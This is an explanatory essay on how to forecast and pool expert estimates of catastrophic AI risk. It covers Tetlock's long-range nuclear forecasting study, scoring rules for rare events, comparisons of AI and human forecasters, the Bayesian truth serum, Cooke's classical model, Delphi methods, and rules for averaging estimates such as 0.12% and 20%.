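| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Everyone became less accurate at longer range, but even the 25-year forecasts beat both rules. Specialists clearly did better than the others on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

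Tetlock and colleagues had wondered whether specialists would exaggerate the danger they studied, which is a common suspicion about AI safety researchers. But when these specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. This is only one field, but it shows that people who make a career of studying a danger don't always overstate it.

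Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not the breakup of countries because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains why countries break up. They think a few questions may have been enough to forecast proliferation well, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it felt its survival was threatened. By 1997, specialists could also learn from countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which had started programmes and given them up. AI researchers forecasting loss of control have no such past cases, so nobody has been able to check whether they know which questions matter.

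### How much the 25-year study shows

The study is weaker evidence about 25-year forecasting than its table suggests. The forecasts were cumulative, so when Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998, everyone who had given it a high chance in 1997 got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. Of the five cases of a country going nuclear counted in the 25-year scores, four had already happened within ten years of the forecast. The fifth was North Korea's 2006 test, which at most 13 people, including four specialists, gave forecasts on in 1988. The forecasters also deserve credit for correctly forecasting that countries would stay non-nuclear for 25 years, but many of those forecasts were easy.

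To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues sought questions about events that happen slowly, have known causes, and have a base rate of roughly 5% to 25% over 25 years. They concede that any skill they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Participants in the study also answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round very small probabilities down to zero. About 65% of the answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a risk of one in a million.

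A forecaster who gives several dates must also make the numbers fit together. If an event has a 10% chance in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 41%

Most people raised their forecasts by less than the formula would give as the period grew longer. Specialists in nuclear weapons came closest to the formula, so on this subject the more accurate group was also more consistent. AI forecasts are harder to check this way, because most people expect the risk to rise as AI improves.

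### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a mostly failed attempt to learn from the many forecasts other people have made for ten or more years ahead. Many of these forecasts were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check, because governments had stopped collecting the necessary figures or sources disagreed.

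Even a clear forecast with a known outcome may reveal little about skill. Most of the forecasters never said how confident they were, so a reader can't tell a bold prediction from a tentative one. Few studies recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted. Often nobody had planned to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to take care.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, even when it wasn't one. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing any major conclusion from the results.

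Tetlock's earlier work provides better evidence, though only over a few years. His experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. That drop in accuracy is smaller than people often claim when they say the experts fell to chance after five years. In the later Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often a year before a question closed as four months before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year before.

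A longer time horizon alone doesn't seem to eliminate forecasting skill, at least over a few years and on familiar subjects, so we can't dismiss the sceptics' low forecasts just because they concern 2100. But the evidence comes from events that happen fairly often, unlike human extinction.

### A rare event that didn't happen

In 1997, Tetlock's 34 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others' was 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also scored better than those who thought it was fragile.

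This is very weak evidence that the specialists understood the danger better. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a worse average Brier score than the others (0.85 against 0.73).

The two groups gave almost the same forecasts, about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years. Knowing who had been more accurate until 2022 therefore doesn't help anyone choose a forecast for 2097.

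### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can fail to expose large errors about rare risks, even over many forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it, and G does too except that G never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100. They say it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's error.

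These huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck, since one of them may face more surprising outcomes. In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions, so F and G would get identical scores whenever the true probability was 1% or more, and all of that luck would cancel out.

The calculation for shared questions is short. Let ε be G's floor of 0.01, and let p be the true probability. When p is below ε, F's expected advantage in logarithmic score is:

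p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≈ p ln(p/ε) − p + ε

As in the original example, suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then, per question:

- F's average advantage is −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4, or 0.000025.
- The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4, so its standard deviation is ε/2, or 0.005.

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average advantage must be 1.645 times its standard error. The number of questions needed is:

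N ≈ (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

The same method gives about 81,000 questions for the Brier score. These are still large numbers, but they are a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score and more than ten million times smaller than their figure for the Brier score.

Most of the 108,000 questions don't help to distinguish F from G, because the two disagree on only 1 in 100 of them. An organiser who suspected that G was wrong about rare events could ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, and would then need about 1,100 questions. G's forecasts would imply that 11 of these events should happen, whereas five or six would happen on average. The approximation is rough with so few events, so a careful organiser would want a few hundred more questions.

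Finding 1,100 such questions would be hard because nobody knows the true probabilities beforehand, but insurance claims, equipment failures and extreme weather might supply them. A tendency to exaggerate small risks can therefore be detected unless the risks are much smaller than these. The number of questions needed is about 10.8/ε, where ε is the lowest probability the forecaster gives. Detecting the tendency in a forecaster who never went below one in a million would take nearly 11 million questions, all about events even rarer than that.

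The gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT is much wider than that. If each of 100 independent disasters had the experts' 3% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, there would be about a 68% chance. A hundred comparable cases could therefore provide fairly good evidence about which group was right, but AI extinction is a single case.

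Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes still holds after this correction. A forecaster might exaggerate the risk of floods but not the risk from AI, and a test on floods wouldn't reveal the difference. The problem comes mostly from novelty, although their mathematical argument makes it look like a problem of rarity.

### What AI forecasters add

AI systems have become about as good as top human forecasters on ordinary questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters ahead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). By July 2026, several systems had scores too close to the superforecasters' to tell apart, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

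Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap could easily be luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places, ahead of every bot.

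Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the ForecastBench result. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the Forecasting Research Institute last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute itself warns that its comparison with superforecasters becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for the autumn. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this weakness, because its professionals answer new questions each season.

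Another of Good Judgment's complaints, that systems can see the current prediction market price on some ForecastBench questions, matters more for AI risk. GPT-4.5's forecasts matched those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. In a post on a forecasting forum, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were shown. Human extinction has no useful market price to copy, because nobody could collect on the bet. A language model may copy published opinions instead, as the models in Kauk's survey may have done.

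Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, instead attributes AI systems' skill to how quickly they can do research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can therefore base nearly every part of a forecast on detailed records, where a person would have to rely on judgement. This helps a lot with forecasting elections, but much less with forecasting AI catastrophe, for which there are few relevant records.

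Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before the Navier–Stokes solution, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts don't think this miss needs a special explanation, because one in 20 of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% will happen. But nearly all the misses have been underestimates. Skill in forecasting elections and interest rates evidently doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting a fast-changing technology, even on questions that resolve within months.

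AI forecasters make some tests more practical. For example, an AI system could answer 100,000 questions, more than any superforecaster would, to test whether it exaggerates small risks.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A government that wants to know how a law restricting AI would change the risk might ask for two conditional forecasts, the chance of catastrophe if it passes the law and the chance if it doesn't. Both forecasts could be accurate and still mislead the government about whether the law would raise or lower the risk.

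Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous. If it is, warning signs will lead the government to pass the law 80% of the time. If it isn't, the government will pass the law 10% of the time. When AI is dangerous, the law cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 15%, and when AI is benign, there is no risk either way. AI is then dangerous in two-thirds of the futures with the law, so the correct conditional forecast with the law is 10%. AI is dangerous in only about 5% of the futures without the law, so the forecast without it is about 1.6%. The law halves the risk, from 6% if the government never passed it to 3% if the government passed it whatever the signs, but the conditional forecasts make it appear that the law makes a catastrophe about six times as likely.

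Those last two figures are causal forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide from an AI forecasting company, also distinguishes causal from conditional forecasts and offers a separate tool for choices the user controls. The cruxes in the 2023 debate study were conditional questions, so the answers are not estimates of what a policy would achieve.

Alexander describes one way to derive a causal forecast from conditional ones. The forecaster makes separate conditional forecasts for each state of the world that might affect both the policy and the outcome. In the example above, forecasting separately for dangerous and benign AI shows that the law helps. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI system. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right factors.

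AI systems may not be ready for this. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the conditional ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better measurement.

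### Games that can be replayed

History happens only once, so nobody can find out whether the chance of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was high or tiny. Tetlock and colleagues proposed using simulations to get around this, because researchers can run them many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. A language model reads a report on the state of a game and forecasts what will happen, then the computer continues the game.

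*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), in a second paper from November, describes a larger version in which researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times to turn 210. If an event happens in ten of the 1,000 continuations, its true probability is about 1%, and researchers can compare a forecast directly with that figure. They tested 24 models, and one set of questions covered only events that happened in at most 5% of continuations. Researchers can easily spot the error of a forecaster like G, who gives 1% to an event that happens once in 1,000 continuations. But a one-in-a-million event would almost certainly never appear, so the games can't test forecasts that small either.

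Researchers can also answer a causal question by changing one thing in a saved game and seeing what follows. *CivWorldBench* (2026) reports such a test of 11 language models. Most predicted the direction of a change's effect better than chance, but they were poor at predicting its size. For AI policy, the size often matters more, since most people agree that safety testing reduces the risk but disagree about whether it reduces it enough to justify the cost.

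*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) finds that more capable models made worse forecasts when a war or conquest in the game suddenly ended a civilisation's steady growth. A model that is better at spotting a pattern may also be too sure that the pattern will continue. If the same is true of human forecasters, success on ordinary questions could be a bad sign for their forecasts of catastrophe, because a catastrophe is by definition a break in the trend. Nobody has shown that superforecasters are too sure that trends will continue, and they do give small probabilities to sudden disasters, but tournaments made up mostly of quiet months would reward that overconfidence.

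Even a sudden war in the game Freeciv follows rules that people wrote years ago and that a language model may have read. A game with fixed rules can't produce kinds of events that nobody has described yet, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have to allow for them.

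## Scoring and combining judgements before the outcome is known

Nobody can grade a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 in time for governments to use the result. Organisers who want to reward good forecasters sooner can score how well people predict one another's forecasts, pay for honesty, or test experts on related questions with known answers. They must then combine many estimates into one, and the rule they choose can make the combined estimate several times higher or lower.

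### Predicting another group's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose randomly dividing forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. The organiser can pay the winners the next day, even if the question is about 2100.

If each team expects the other to be careful and honest, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer the stable "Schelling point", an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. But other answers can be stable too, in the sense that nobody would gain by switching alone. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win only if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all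 say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each of these answers would be stable. Only 500 million is stable if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it gets the same answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 vaccinations. One group could win $100 for accuracy, a second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. When the researchers scored ranges instead of single best guesses, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

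Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that these participants were predicting the forecasts of people they had reason to think were more skilled, so the experiment is weaker evidence about two evenly matched teams. It also covered less than four weeks. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' median estimates were similar, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt. Karger, Tetlock and Atanasov concede in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that such agreement may reflect "shared misconceptions".

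Lehmann cites a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved their judgements of low-probability events about as much as scoring them with the Brier score did.

For AI, the main difficulty is that everyone knows the two camps exist. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's best report is:

report = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × forecast expected from others

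Here w is the weight the forecaster gives to being right rather than winning the prize. The model assumes that people have no reason to expect others to see things differently, so a forecaster's own estimate equals the report they expect from the other team. But if someone believes the risk is 20%, expects the other team to say 1%, and gives being right a weight of only 0.1, their best report is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. Published figures make this worse, because two teams could both repeat the XPT's 0.38% and collect their prizes without making their own estimates.

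A forecaster who has found important evidence that others have missed has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people can look up, but less with a judgement that took someone ten years of research to form.

### Did the best predictors of others give lower risks?

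The XPT also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. One reading is that people who understood their opponents' arguments better were less worried.

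The pattern could also come from people assuming that others think as they do. Suppose the true median is 1%, and everyone guesses a median halfway between 1% and their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.4% guesses 0.7% and misses by 0.3 percentage points. Someone whose estimate is 30% guesses 15.5% and misses by 14.5. Both made the same mistake, but the person with the higher estimate looks far worse at understanding others. If the group's median were 50%, the person with the lower estimate would look worse.

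The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. Until it has an answer, the result is weak evidence for low estimates, especially since participants' accuracy on resolved questions was not clearly related to how worried they were about AI.

Karger, Tetlock and Atanasov also propose scoring explanations. A team would earn points when its explanation made other forecasters more accurate on questions with early answers:

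improvement = (old forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)²

If an argument moves a reader's forecast from 60% to 80% and the event then happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04, an improvement of 0.12. An argument that persuaded many people but made their forecasts worse would lose points. This could be a useful test of arguments about AI, although it would cover only the parts with consequences in the next few years.

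### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each option. For a person who chose answer k, the usual form of the score is:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

In this formula, x̄ⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, yⱼ is the person's prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero for a perfect one.

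Suppose 100 researchers say whether the chance of AI extinction by 2100 is above 1%. Thirty say yes, and predict that 40% of the group will say yes. Seventy say no, and predict that 15% will say yes.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Share who chose it | 30% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of predicted shares | 20.1% | 76.6% |
| First term | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Second term | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Total score | 0.38 | −0.16 |

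"Yes" wins, although most people said no, because it was more common than people had predicted. People tend to treat their own view as a clue to what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than the rest of the group does. This gives them a reason to answer honestly, because they expect their true answer to be more common than the group predicts. The incentive holds on average, before anyone sees the results, but in this example the people who said no would have scored higher by lying.

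The proof requires a large group, multiple-choice questions and everyone else to answer honestly. It also assumes that people would share the same expectations about the group if they set their own views aside. Lehmann notes that real participants often start with very different expectations. Participants can also earn at least as much by colluding on false answers as by telling the truth. In an experiment on a related method, players quickly learned to collude and were less truthful than people who received a flat fee.

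Most experiments on the truth serum have tested the effect of telling participants that honesty will maximize their reward, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works quite well. In one study, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. Another group that answered hypothetically, but was first told that honesty would maximize their reward, said 47%. This is little evidence for the formula, because the claim about honesty may work whether or not the formula does. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and doesn't yet recommend any for use in policy.

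Even a perfect truth serum would measure only sincerity. It might show whether AI executives believe their own warnings, or whether some people state a high p(doom) to fit in. But most XPT participants probably believed what they wrote, and two sincere people's probabilities of extinction can still differ by a factor of 100.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts' accuracy with questions to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't. Analysts have applied it to nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and the sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's lowest value once, in each of the two middle intervals nine times, and above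 the highest value once.

The analyst measures how far the expert's actual shares, sᵢ, depart from these expected shares, pᵢ:

D = Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's statistical accuracy is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would depart at least this far through bad luck. For N questions, it is roughly the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2ND. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrow:

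informativeness = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that falls in each interval. The expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times informativeness.

Suppose two experts, Clara and David, answer 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Clara gives 20, 50 and 80 for every question, and David gives 45, 50 and 55.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Truths in the four intervals | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
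| D | 0.022 | 0.311 |
| 2ND | 0.89 | 12.45 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Informativeness | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Accuracy × informativeness | 0.187 | 0.011 |
| Share of the weight | 95% | 5% |

David's answers are nearly eight times as informative, but his 90% ranges contain the truth only 12 times out of 20. Many analysts would drop him altogether because they require a minimum accuracy score, such as 0.05.

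The weights can greatly affect the combined forecast. If Clara puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and David puts it at 0.12%, their weighted average is about 19%. If they swap estimates but keep their weights, it is about 1.2%.

Weights can look good because an analyst tests them on the same questions that produced them. Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed this in 2017 with data from 33 studies, setting the weights on 80% of each study's calibration questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted combinations beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. They scored higher because they were more informative, though they were less statistically accurate than equal weights. This may suit an engineer who needs a usable range, but it is less attractive to someone worried about missing a rare disaster.

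For AI catastrophe, an analyst would need calibration questions that test the relevant judgement. Questions about scores on unpublished AI tests could show which experts understand the technology. Historical questions, such as how long governments took to regulate other technologies after a serious accident, might test judgement about institutions. Questions drawn from records of failed safety tests could show who has a realistic idea of how often testing misses a fault. The analyst could then give one expert more weight on AI's abilities and another more weight on how governments will respond.

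But nobody has a set of past cases in which a more capable AI system tried to disempower humanity. The disempowerment premise also contributed most to the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Calibration questions would therefore best cover the parts of the argument where Carlsmith and Soares disagree least.

### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Other procedures are meant to improve the estimates before anyone combines them. One is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Participants read one another's reasons and then revise their answers anonymously, as in the 2026 survey of 272 experts on AI risks. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or admit a change of mind.

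The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed largely for environmental risks, adds direct discussion. Its name stands for the four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Experts research the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. **Discuss.** They see one another's answers without names, compare evidence and settle what the question means.
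3. **Estimate.** They privately give a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the answers mathematically, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate individuals in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Most of these experiments used questions whose answers researchers could check, often in an almanac. A group can correct simple errors on such questions by sharing facts.

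People may share all their facts about AI extinction and still disagree, as they did in the XPT. They may also move towards the group's median because standing out is uncomfortable. An organiser can detect some of this conformity by recording why each person changed an answer. If most people move without citing new evidence, the narrower range in the final round reflects conformity more than knowledge.

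### Elicitation in models of AI risk

Structured procedures are more promising when experts estimate smaller quantities. Jackson and colleagues compare two kinds of model for risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. One breaks a scenario into steps and estimates how much AI changes each one. The other is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each event changes the probability of others, which analysts can update when new evidence arrives.

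Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected annual damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million. If experts think a new AI model would raise attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage becomes $225 million. These numbers are invented, but investigators could later compare real estimates with police and insurance records.

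In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI and their colleagues built nine cyber risk models of roughly this kind. They used a Delphi study to ask experts what scores on hacking tests implied for the steps of an attack, and asked language models to estimate the same quantities. Language models are cheap to use, but, as in Kauk's survey, their agreement adds little evidence.

Jackson and colleagues warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts, even for a Bayesian network, which may need a separate probability for every combination of causes. Five yes-or-no causes have 32 combinations. Experts get tired and may start giving answers that look consistent without thinking about each one.

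### Averaging 0.12% and 20%

The 2023 debate study ended with medians of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 10.06%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = √(0.0012/0.9988 × 0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.0173

The geometric mean of the odds converts back to a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the arithmetic mean. Forecasters use odds because the geometric means of the probabilities themselves don't sum to 100%. Here they would be 1.5% for catastrophe and 89.4% for no catastrophe, a total of about 91%.

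The arithmetic mean is right when one of two theories must be true and an onlooker gives each a 50% chance. If the sceptics' theory implies a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and the worried group's implies 20%, the law of total probability gives 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 10%. Even if the sceptics' theory implied 0%, the total would still be 10%, unless the onlooker took the sceptics' confidence as evidence for their theory.

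The geometric mean of odds is more natural when forecasters have roughly equal skill and noisy readings of the same evidence. It treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as about as large as a move from 1% to 9%, whereas the arithmetic mean barely changes in response to the first. It is also consistent with Bayes' rule, because if both forecasters see new evidence that multiplies their odds by 5, the pooled odds also rise by a factor of 5. The arithmetic mean rises to only 28%, a 3.5-fold increase in odds, unless whoever combines the forecasts also gives more weight to the forecaster who predicted the evidence better.

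Each rule has a weakness when someone gives an extreme answer. If nine people say 10% and one says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 9%, but the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 99%, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.3%. The median ignores the extreme answer in both groups, which is safer if the person who gave it was careless but discards useful information if they know something the others don't.

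Averaging forecasts, by any method, gives the wrong answer when the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from a 1% base rate, find different evidence, and each arrive at 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 25. Someone who combined both would have odds of about 6 to 1, or 86%, but any average of the two forecasts is 20%. If both forecasters had relied on the same evidence, such as the same book, 20% would be right. Most people in the AI dispute are probably closer to that case.

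### The "Dissolving AI Risk" calculation

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, shows how much these choices can change an answer. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking them to estimate the probabilities of six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI system out of human control, but the essay's headline figure, from the same survey, is 1.6%.

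The writer got the 1.6% estimate using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer picked one answer for each of the six steps, possibly from different people, and multiplied them. Many of the products were tiny, because a single answer of 1% keeps the product at 1% or less, however high the other answers are. In about half the simulations the risk was below 3%. The 1.6% estimate is the geometric mean of odds across all 5,000.

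Readers objected to mixing different people's answers. One imagined Aida, who gives each of six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so their arithmetic mean is 47%. If a computer shuffles their answers to simulate more people, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most simulated people are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. Neither Aida nor Bjorn holds such a mixed view, and one underlying disagreement probably explains why they differ on all six steps.

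The writer replied that answers in the survey were only modestly correlated, and calculated the results with each person's answers kept together.

| Rule | Answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Shuffling therefore affects the result, but the averaging rule affects it much more. In response to another reader's question, the writer removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers had made the headline result much lower.

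The strongest objection to the 1.6% figure is that it can't be the overall risk if the simulations are taken as equally likely descriptions of the world. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations, and those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the total. Someone deciding whether to accept a bet at given odds should use the arithmetic mean of the simulations, 9.6%. The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way of pooling the original 42 opinions, before anyone treats them as possible worlds.

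An average probability can hide a useful distinction. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10% chance of fire each year because a bad electrician wired some of them. Those houses have a 50% chance and the rest have 1%. An owner should find out who wired their house before deciding whether to move, but until they do, an insurer should still charge for a 10% risk. Similarly, research that showed whether AI systems can be contained might be more useful than a better average of catastrophe forecasts.

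The choice of experts affected the result less than the choice of averaging rule. Fourteen of the 42 respondents called themselves at least marginally expert, and multiplying their average answers gave 29.6%, about 1.6 times the figure for the whole group. Changing the averaging rule while keeping each person's answers together changed the result by a factor of 7.5.

In the XPT, by contrast, the choice of experts mattered more than the choice of averaging rule. The AI experts' 3% was eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, while the arithmetic mean of the two, 1.7%, is 1.6 times the geometric mean of odds, 1.1%. The averaging rule matters most when opinions are furthest apart, as in the debate study. In the earlier example with invented costs, a government should prefer monitoring to no safeguards if the chance that AI is dangerous is above about 2.4%. If it treated the debate study's figures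 as estimates of that chance, it would start monitoring if it used the arithmetic mean but not if it used the geometric mean of odds. An organiser should therefore announce the rule, and the reason for it, before anyone sees the estimates.
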